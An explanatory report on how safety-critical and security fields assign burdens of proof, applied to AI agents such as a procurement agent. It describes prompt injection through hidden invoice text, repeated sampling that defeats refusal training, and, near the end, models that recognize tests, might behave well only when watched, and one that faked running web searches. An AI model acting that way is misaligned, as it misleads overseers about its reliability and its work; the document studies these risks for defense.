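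The NRC therefore requires an applicant to assume that the software fails and work out what would happen to the plant, rather than to find the hidden software error. The analysis must cover software that does nothing when the plant needs it and software that acts when it should not. If one part of the emergency cooling system starts by mistake and the displays wrongly show that the whole system is working, operators may take longer to respond than if nothing had started.

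An applicant can overcome the presumption of failure in several ways. One is diversity, in which different parts of the system have different designs and each can do the job alone. Those parts cannot share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could disable the safety function, or engineering tools whose failure could affect them all. Testing alone is enough only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program's logic, which is realistic only for very simple devices. The NRC will also consider other methods, such as an independent timer that puts the equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding.

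If the applicant cannot rule out a failure, it can provide a backup that is unlikely to share the flaw. The backup can be an operator with a manual control, if the operator has time to act. The applicant can also show that the consequences would stay within accepted limits. The NRC expects a more rigorous analysis for the system that shuts down the reactor than for the one that cools the control room. But if an applicant connects a minor system to a critical one, it must assess the minor system by methods that suit the critical one.

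### How the NRC revised its policy

The NRC's 1993 policy required applicants to analyze each assumed common-cause failure for each accident in a plant's safety analysis. It also required a diverse backup if the failure could disable a safety function. According to a later NRC paper, the commissioners called the detailed requirements their staff had proposed for manual controls "highly prescriptive" and approved them only as general guidance. The American Nuclear Society reported that an outside committee later judged the NRC's position on common-cause software failure to be correct.

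In 2022 NRC staff proposed giving applicants more freedom to use risk analysis. The commissioners agreed in May 2023. Veil's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023), a memorandum to NRC staff, contains the new text. An applicant must now show that a common-cause failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is "not risk significant". If the failure is risk significant and the applicant's other defenses are inadequate, the applicant must provide a diverse backup.

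This gives applicants another way to meet the burden of proof but doesn't shift that burden to the NRC. Staff had written that the applicant's assessment "may" demonstrate one of these things, and the commissioners changed the word to "must", as the marked-up version in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows. An applicant doesn't necessarily need a reliable estimate of how often the software will fail. It could instead assume that the software fails and show that the plant's overall risk barely rises.

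The NRC proposed further changes in 2026, under a presidential order to revise its regulations. A package issued in July would let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria, the basic requirements for reactor design, in their license applications instead of requesting separate exemptions. The chairman, Ho Nieh, said it would remove "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC). He hoped to have a final version before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In November the NRC published draft guidance removing language that seemed to bar plant owners from making certain digital changes to reactor protection systems (Headwaters Wire, *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance*, 2026).

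The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the July package but warned that removing prescriptive rules could introduce new safety vulnerabilities. Its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) notes that some existing requirements, such as planning for a total loss of power, came from experience with conventional water-cooled reactors. A new type of reactor might meet all of those requirements and still have weaknesses that nobody has listed.

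### What AI agents have and lack

The aviation and nuclear presumptions each specify a failure and what a company must show to overcome the presumption. They also lead to designs that survive the failure.

Known types of AI failure include prompt injection and jailbreaks. Nobody can list every input that causes them, but the NRC's policy on software shows that a presumption of failure can work without such a list. A company with a procurement agent can assume that the model will follow any instruction in a supplier's document, then work out what the agent could pay, read or delete. There may also be types of failure that nobody has identified yet. Aircraft engineers had decades of experience with fatigue before the Aloha accident, while companies have used AI agents for only a few years.

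AI has no widely accepted counterpart to the NRC's criteria for overcoming the presumption of failure. Exhaustive testing is impossible for a language model. If a model processes text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible messages of just 100 units. A safety case could present an argument that a particular deployment is safe, but its author would still need an agreed standard to meet.

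Diversity is more promising. Suppose the company has a second copy of the same model check the procurement agent's payments. If both copies read the same forged invoice, text that deceives one may well deceive the other, just as two reactor channels running the same software can fail together. A model from another developer might help, but it could have a similar weakness. An ordinary program that blocks payments to any bank account added in the past 30 days is a better backup because it does not interpret the invoice.

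An employee who approves payments can also serve as a backup. The NRC requires control room displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail along with the digital system, unless the plant's design offers comparable safety in another way. The equivalent for the procurement agent is to show the employee the bank details from the company's own vendor register. If the employee sees only the agent's summary, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the employee sees.

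The company can build a system that survives an attack even if the model does not resist it. Damage tolerance suggests how to calculate the limits, although attacks on software can do their harm much faster than cracks. Let $r$ be the number of payments the agent can make per hour, $v$ the largest amount it can pay at once, and $t$ the number of hours before someone notices an attack and stops it. The largest possible loss from payments is then

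$$L = r \times v \times t.$$

With 100 payments an hour, a limit of $5,000 per payment and a two-hour delay, the loss could reach $1 million. If staff only review the logs once a week, it could reach $84 million. The company could reduce the possible loss to $100,000 by allowing only ten payments an hour and keeping the two-hour delay.

The calculation, like an aircraft inspection, works only if people can detect the damage. If the logs look normal during an attack, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, the company cannot assume a two-hour delay. It also needs to repeat the analysis when it gives the agent a new tool or replaces the model, much as the FAA requires when an aircraft is altered.

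### Risk thresholds for military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that people promoting military AI are excusing it from standards that other dangerous technologies had to meet. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act to reduce it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West trace such thresholds to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept.

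According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and AI safety organizations now do both, and they justify weaker standards by pointing to an arms race with China. Khlaaf and West accuse them of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering but changing its meaning. For example, engineers traditionally use a safety case to show that a system meets a preset threshold. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead described using a safety case to set the target for robustness.

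Khlaaf and West also criticize general tests of AI models. Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design against requirements for that type of aircraft, and issue no certificate for vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West argue that a model's scores on puzzles or other generic tasks provide little evidence about whether it can safely help select military targets. They say a US Department of Defense task force took this general approach, and that its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". But the Navy's chief information officer had said that commercial models were not recommended for operational use.

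Khlaaf and West would not accept average human performance as the threshold either, because AI systems fail in unpredictably different ways from people. That difference counts against letting a deployer show only that its agent is no easier to defraud than its clerks.

The paper gives good reasons to think AI lacks agreed thresholds for these uses. Its claim that deployed systems fall far short of other industries' thresholds has less support, because the paper does not measure any system against one.

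One possible reply is that the established thresholds were built for failures that are physical, well understood and not chosen by an opponent. The first two points describe cracks in metal fairly well, but not the hidden software errors that the NRC's policy covers. Those errors are not physical, and the NRC adopted its presumption because engineers could not fully understand or test for them.

The point about an opponent is stronger. A crack grows at the same rate whatever the inspection schedule, but an attacker who learns the schedule can strike just after an inspection. Attacks also lack the stable frequencies on which many nuclear thresholds are based. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes draft guidance, which accompanied the July 2026 proposals, under which designers could generally ignore accidents that begin less than once in a million years of reactor operation.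 A particular prompt injection might never happen until someone publishes a working method, and then happen every hour.

The NRC's policy on software failure is mostly about accidental errors too. When an applicant describes cybersecurity features in a safety system, NRC staff review them only to make sure they don't interfere with the system's reliability or its ability to perform its function. Security comes under separate regulations, which the NRC (2026) proposed to overhaul in June.

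But nuclear regulators have also presumed a deliberate attack. Since 2009 the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. They have to show that the reactor core would stay cooled or the containment building intact, and that the spent fuel would remain protected. They do not have to estimate how often terrorists might attempt such an attack. In December 2025 the NRC proposed an expiry date for this rule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025).

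Khlaaf and West describe the number of risks from AI as "intractable". They conclude that AI systems should stay out of critical uses until someone can show that they meet the numerical thresholds. An opponent could conclude instead that such thresholds don't suit AI. The disagreement is again about the default when nobody can calculate the risk. With the procurement agent, a company can often avoid the problem by capping the loss, whatever the probability of an attack. Khlaaf and West's argument is stronger for a system that recommends military targets, because one wrong recommendation can kill people and no spending limit can contain that harm.

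## How do fields that face deliberate attackers decide what is secure enough?

Attacks have no stable frequency, so security engineers rarely promise that a system will fail less than once in a given number of years. They usually specify a kind of attacker and claim that the system can withstand it, or claim that a break-in can do only limited damage. Cryptographers, nuclear regulators, product certifiers and network engineers all make such claims but ask for different evidence.

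| Field | Assumed attacker | Claim to support | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Knows everything except the key | The best known attack costs more than a set amount of computation | Anyone who cares to try |
| Nuclear plant security | An armed group that the regulator describes | The plant's defenses stop the group from causing a meltdown | The regulator, through mock assaults |
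| Product certification | Someone with a graded amount of time, skill and equipment | An attacker of that grade cannot defeat the product | An approved laboratory and a national body |
| Zero trust networks | Someone already inside | Software checks every request, and a stolen account reaches little | Usually the operator |

### Ciphers that the enemy can study

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, including that the system must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, has to stay hidden. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. It is practical because an army can change a stolen key in a day but may need years to replace a machine that thousands of soldiers have handled.

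The principle also affects what counts as evidence. If a cipher has resisted only people who didn't know how it worked, that is weak evidence that it will resist an attacker who does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore chooses many encryption standards through public competitions. Teams submit full designs, and anyone, including rival teams, may attack them while NIST narrows the field over several rounds. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001, was chosen this way. NIST has since used the same method to find schemes that would withstand quantum computers, although nobody has yet built one powerful enough to break today's encryption. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists six public conferences on the effort between 2018 and 2025.

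NIST asks that the best known attack on a cryptographic scheme require enough computation, but it does not ask for proof that the scheme is unbreakable. At the lowest of its post-quantum security levels, breaking a scheme should take at least as much work as finding a 128-bit AES key by trying every possibility, which NIST puts at about $2^{143}$ elementary logic operations.

Cryptographers also measure how close attackers have come. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin is left. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview made an attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack does not break the full cipher, and it is far from practical because it requires about $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice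 to be encrypted under the same key.

### A scheme withdrawn in the third round

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a recipient check who signed a message. In May 2026, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of a competition for additional post-quantum signatures. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) quotes NIST's reasons for advancing HAWK, which were its strong performance and simple arithmetic. NIST also encouraged researchers to study the scheme's mathematical assumptions further.

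People who claim that a scheme is broken also have a burden of proof. In June four researchers conjectured that an attacker could recover the secret keys of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, in polynomial time, in which case longer keys would give little protection. They acknowledged that they had not tested their assumptions. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, spent two days implementing the attack with the help of AI models. The attack keeps guessing until it succeeds. When Saarinen doubled the size of the problem, a quantity that drives the number of guesses became about 360 times larger, far more than the conjecture allowed.

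Anthropic met that burden in July. Its model had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the regular grid of points that the scheme's security depends on. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would make an attack easier, but had not found one in HAWK that an attacker could use. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to recover a key.

| Version | Work before | Work after | Reduction |
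|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ | About 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ | About 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ | About $10^{32}$ times |

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered as a target for attackers, and Anthropic's code recovers one of its keys in under four hours on a large server. The two larger versions remain out of reach. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 10 million years to complete $2^{108}$. But both had fallen below NIST's benchmarks of $2^{143}$ for HAWK-512 and $2^{272}$ for HAWK-1024. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it. They said straightforward repairs, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would make it uncompetitive.

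The competition served its purpose, since the attack came before anyone had deployed HAWK. But people who rely on such competitions should worry about how little effort the attack took. HAWK had come through two years of expert review, according to Anthropic, and the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in lattices. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, fared worse. In 2022, after it had spent years in that competition, researchers broke it completely in about an hour on a laptop. Newer designs can fail much sooner. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) counts 104 public findings in three days against the candidates in a Chinese competition, and researchers broke five of the designs on the second day.

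### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies have reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods.

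They did not name the affected algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings break those algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

The statement describes best practice in cryptography as one where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But if the weaknesses have always existed, the affected algorithms had them while they were earning that trust. In that case, users were partly mistaken about how secure the algorithms were, though they may have been right to rely on the evidence they had.

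Anyone could run Anthropic's code against HAWK, but for the December findings the public has to take the word of the two companies and of governments that know more. British officials confirmed that the discovery exists and saw no immediate threat, according to a news report reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Secrecy is easy to justify here because a published method could help attackers, but it leaves other organizations to choose a default with very little information. The US National Security Agency had already chosen one on December 2, when it pressed operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). One of its reasons was that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

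Anthropic had also published results in November about the lattice mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on those standards. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, but using systems that let operators quickly replace any one scheme. It also urged AI developers to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each, since readers need to know the effort to judge how strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is secure.

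### Where AI models differ from ciphers

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to AI agents almost unchanged. A company should not rely on keeping its procurement agent's instructions or filters secret, because an attacker can often rent the same model and practice attacks on it. Evidence that a defense holds should come from testers who know how it works.

But a model has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. If someone finds wording that deceives the procurement agent, the company cannot restore security by changing one short secret. Cryptographers can also usually make a scheme harder to attack by lengthening the key, and they can estimate how much harder. No known setting of a language model has such a predictable effect on how hard it is to attack.

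Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a break. For example, Anthropic's code signs a message with the key it recovered, and NIST's reference software accepts the signature. But deciding whether an AI agent has misbehaved can take judgment, since a payment to a new supplier may be fraud or ordinary business.

AES has stayed the same since 2001, so 25 years of attacks are all evidence about the cipher in use today. A company, however, may replace its AI agent's model several times a year. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) notes that nobody can reliably predict a model's behavior on new inputs, even ones very similar to its training data. The old model's record under attack is therefore weak evidence about the new one.

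### The attackers a nuclear plant must defeat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the attackers that a nuclear plant's operator must be able to defeat, since a plant cannot publish its guards' plans and invite strangers to attack. This description, called the "design basis threat", has been part of the regulations since 1979, and operators must defend against it "with high assurance", according to the NRC. The rule, published in the online federal code eCFR, covers violent assault, stealth and deception. A later revision added attackers who come by water or through the internet and are "willing to kill or be killed", but not attacks from the air, according to World Nuclear News. The public text is general, and the NRC keeps the details of the assumed attacking force secret.

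Under another federal regulation, operators do not have to protect their plants against attacks by enemies of the United States, which leaves stronger attackers, such as a foreign army, to the government. No agreed rule divides responsibility this way for AI agents, so a company could reasonably ask whether its procurement agent has to withstand a foreign intelligence service or only ordinary fraudsters.

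The NRC tests operators with mock assaults, in which a force with the characteristics of the design basis threat attacks the plant and the plant's guards respond. The attackers try to disable a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 18 inspections in 2025, one of them at a facility that processes nuclear fuel. The NRC ran 33 exercises during these inspections and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Three more exercises were canceled.

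Earlier results were much worse. Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security in advance. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the NRC. Lyman writes that in April 2026 the commissioners decided that plants would run the exercises themselves by 2028 while the NRC observed. The former Navy SEAL who led the tests in the 1990s called a similar proposal "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". The objection resembles the one against letting AI developers choose their own auditors, because a plant that designs its own test can choose attacks it expects to defeat.

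Lyman also objects to a proposed NRC rule under which a deliberately caused meltdown would not count as sabotage if the public's radiation doses stayed within set limits. If Lyman is reading the rule correctly, it would reduce the operator's burden by changing which losses count, without assuming a weaker attacker.

Mock assaults test guards, alarms and barriers together. That would suit an AI agent too, because its safety depends on permissions and human checks as well as on the model. The comparison fails over repetition. An armed group probably gets one attempt and may die in it. Someone attacking the procurement agent can send hundreds of invoices at almost no cost, then use whichever one works against other companies. Suppose each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, which is about the share of the 2025 exercises that the NRC rated ineffective. The chance that at least one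 of 50 attempts succeeds would be

$$1 - 0.94^{50} \approx 95\%.$$

### Grading a product by the attacker's effort

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer states which threats its product resists and under what assumptions. An approved laboratory tests those claims, and a national body issues the certificate.

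The laboratory looks for ways to defeat the product and scores each attack by how much time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access and equipment it requires. In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, up to a month of work adds 4 points and the need for an expert adds 6. Public documentation, unlimited access and standard equipment add none. An attack that takes an expert a month and requires nothing else special therefore scores 10. If that is the easiest attack, the product resists only attackers with "basic" potential. To count as resistant to attackers with "high" potential, it must have no workable attack that scores below 25.

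A certificate also depends on the manufacturer's assumptions. In 2002 Microsoft obtained one for Windows 2000 at the fourth of seven assurance levels. The requirements were written for a setting where users were well managed and not hostile, and where attempts to break in were inadvertent or casual. Even if Windows 2000 met every requirement, the certificate was little help to a company whose computers faced criminals on the internet.

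Such a score would be useful for AI agents because buyers would learn how capable an attacker the agent had withstood. But AI can change an attack's score even when the product doesn't change. If a layperson with an AI model can do in a day what used to take an expert a month, the 10 points in the example fall to zero. Evaluators would also have to decide how to score $100,000 of computing, which took the place of a good deal of expertise in the attack on HAWK.

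The certificate would also be hard to keep current. It applies to one version of a product in a stated configuration, and an evaluation can take months. By the time the laboratory finished evaluating the procurement agent, the developer might have updated the model and the company might have connected the agent to three new tools.

### Assuming the intruder is already inside

Many companies used to trust any computer behind their firewall, so an intruder who got past it once could often reach much of the network. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), NIST advised organizations to assume that an attacker is already inside. A computer is not trusted just because it is on the network. Instead, software decides each access request based on factors such as who is asking, the condition of their device and the sensitivity of the data, and grants only the access needed for that session.

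An operator of such a network has to show that the software checks every request and that one stolen password gives access to very little, but not that intruders stay out, which few could show. NIST set no numerical limit on the damage, so two companies could both follow its advice and accept very different losses.

This approach fits AI agents better than the other three. Rescorla describes the current best practice for agents in similar terms: assume that the model will misbehave and try to limit the damage. This is possible because the model cannot send a payment by itself. It has to send a structured request to a surrounding program, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, and the wrapper runs the payment tool. Engineers can write ordinary rules into the wrapper that always block certain requests, and those rules are much more predictable than the model.

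The fit is still imperfect, because zero trust depends heavily on checking who is making a request. After a prompt injection, the procurement agent is a confused deputy whose requests still carry a valid identity. NIST warned of a similar danger from software agents in 2020. The wrapper can confirm that the agent requested a payment and is allowed to make payments of that size, but not whether the request originated with the finance department or with white text hidden in an invoice.

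The company therefore has to limit the damage from requests that pass every identity check, which requires knowing what each tool can do. Rescorla warns that this can be very difficult, because some tools only look up information while others can run any command on the user's computer.

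## How much can testing show?

A company that cannot tell how much damage an agent's tools might do relies more heavily on the agent behaving well, and the usual evidence for that is testing. Testing has statistical limits even when nobody is trying to break the system, and engineers of safety-critical software had worked these out by the early 1990s.

### One failure in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for systems such as flight controls. If failures arrive at a steady rate, a computer that just meets this requirement will run for an average of ten hours divided by one billionth, or ten billion hours, before it first fails. Testing many copies in parallel shortens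 the wait, but not enough to make the test practical.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is also a poor basis for estimating a rate, so a convincing test would take longer still.

The requirement is less extreme than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour, ten times the rate in Butler and Finelli's example. If each of 1,000 aircraft carried this system, the chance of at least one such failure over 30 years would be about 10%, and each aircraft has many other critical systems.

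Developers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, so they might hope to plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 3 in a quadrillion. By this extrapolation, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate, and the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All six estimates depend on each curve keeping its shape many orders of magnitude beyond the data.

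Debugging slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rare ones. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it might be than the old one.

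Having several separately written programs vote on each output doesn't avoid the problem either. Like reactor channels that run the same software, the programs add much less safety if they share a weakness. To show that they don't, testers must measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program were run on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A company that has a second AI model check the first would likewise have to measure how often a deceptive invoice gets past both.

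Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the ten billion hours shrink to about 16 months. An agent that handles a few invoices a day might qualify, if someone can check each result just as quickly.

### What a clean record supports

Most AI deployers would be satisfied with a failure rate much higher than one in a billion. For a more modest claim, a simple formula gives the amount of testing needed. Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability $p$, and that the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

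$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean trials, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For 99% confidence they need about 4,600 trials, because $\ln 0.01$ is about $-4.6$. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) contains tables of these numbers for safety engineers.

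Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how long the good record will last. They show that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing, should expect it to survive another $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A thousand hours of testing without a failure give only a 50% chance of another thousand without one, and about a 9% chance of another 10,000. Much higher confidence has to come from something other than the test results. A developer's past successes add little. If all ten of its earlier products met their targets, a similar calculation gives a 92% chance that the next one will, even if the products are truly alike.

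Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody can validate ultra-high reliability in complex software, because too little evidence is available. They suggest one solution is to design the software's surroundings so that they don't require such reliability. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A regulator of AI agents could set a similar cap, for example by forbidding companies to assume that a model resists more than 99% of attacks, however well it did in tests.

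The $3/n$ limit also has strict conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood require the trials to be independent, the failure probability to stay constant, the testers to notice every failure, and future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

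Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, doubt that software often meets the conditions. One of their examples is a program that mishandles leap days. If it starts running on March 1, 2016, it will have run for about 35,000 hours without failure by February 28, 2020. The formula then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 11,700 hours, but the program is certain to fail the next day.

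### A thousand attempts

Suppose that testers send the procurement agent 3,000 malicious invoices and it pays none of them. If the conditions hold, they can claim that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. That sounds reassuring, but an attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts works is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

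| Clean trials | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The agent may be far more robust than these limits imply, but a company with the burden of proof cannot rely on robustness that its tests don't show. In the earlier cost calculation, the procurement agent was worth deploying only if the yearly probability of compromise was below 1%. If 1,000 attacks reach the agent in a year, the company would need about 300,000 trials without a compromise to support the claim that the probability is that low.

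An attacker can get a harmful answer by repeating a request without changing a word. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose with some randomness and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

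Another model judged the answers, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark 63% of the requests. The judge was probably more accurate than this, since it marked only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, but some of the increase may still come from its errors.

### When the attacker picks the inputs

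The 63% figure is still based on the assumptions that the attacker's attempts resemble the testers' and that the attacker learns nothing from a failed one. Real attackers can find attacks the testers did not try, and they can learn from failures. If the procurement agent replies that it cannot change a vendor's bank details without approval from the finance department, the attacker's next invoice can include a forged approval. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures at deployment scale by multiplying a tested failure rate by the number of queries, but offers this only as a first approximation that leaves out adaptive and adversarial behavior.

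The larger problem is that a failure rate is an average over whatever inputs the testers chose. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that input $x$ makes the agent fail. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that the testers choose $x$, and $A(x)$ the probability that the attacker does. The two failure rates are

$$p_D = \sum_x D(x)f(x), \qquad p_A = \sum_x A(x)f(x).$$

A clean test puts a limit on $p_D$. If the attacker is never more than $M$ times as likely as the testers to choose any given input, then the attacker's success rate, $p_A$, is at most $M \times p_D$. If the test limits $p_D to 0.1%, an $M$ of 1,000 raises the limit on $p_A$ to 100%. In practice $M$ could be far larger, because random testing might have had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of including the wording that the attacker uses every time. The limit on $p_D$ can therefore be correct without giving a useful limit on $p_A$.

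Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how likely a model is to answer it harmfully. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of their harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the new versions more effective as attacks. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when the request asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". Testers who sent the original request 3,000 times would almost certainly have recorded no failures, even though an attacker who used the second wording would have succeeded about one time in five.

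Red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers, finds many more failures than random sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't give the probability of those failures, because testers deliberately concentrate on prompts that work. The result is hard to interpret even when no attack succeeds. If a team builds 3,000 attacks from ten templates, and the variants of each template nearly always succeed or fail together, the team has run something closer to ten independent trials. If all ten fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 26%. A single successful attack, however, is enough to prove that the tested version is vulnerable.

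### Updates and recognizable tests

Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to software restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless the developer can justify keeping the old evidence. They compare two programs, one that runs for 10,000 hours without failing and one that fails ten times in that time and has each fault fixed. Neither has any known faults at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to fail again in the next 10,000 hours.

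At 1,000 trials a day, a 300,000-trial test of the procurement agent would take 300 days. If the developer released a new model every four months, the company would never finish testing one before the next came out.

Old evidence can still help predict ordinary behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, nine of the rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. But GPT-5.1 had introduced a kind that nobody had been tracking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For many kinds, the rate also varied more while a single model was in service than between successive models, perhaps partly because the models' instructions were updated.

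Tests are also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to sort tests from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. In tests designed to catch misaligned behavior, the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that can recognize a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one.

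In the worst case, a model would behave well whenever it recognized a test. If it recognized 99% of 3,000 trials, only the remaining 30 would provide evidence about its behavior in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 10%. The procurement agent, for example, might look harder for hidden instructions when an invoice comes from an obviously invented company.

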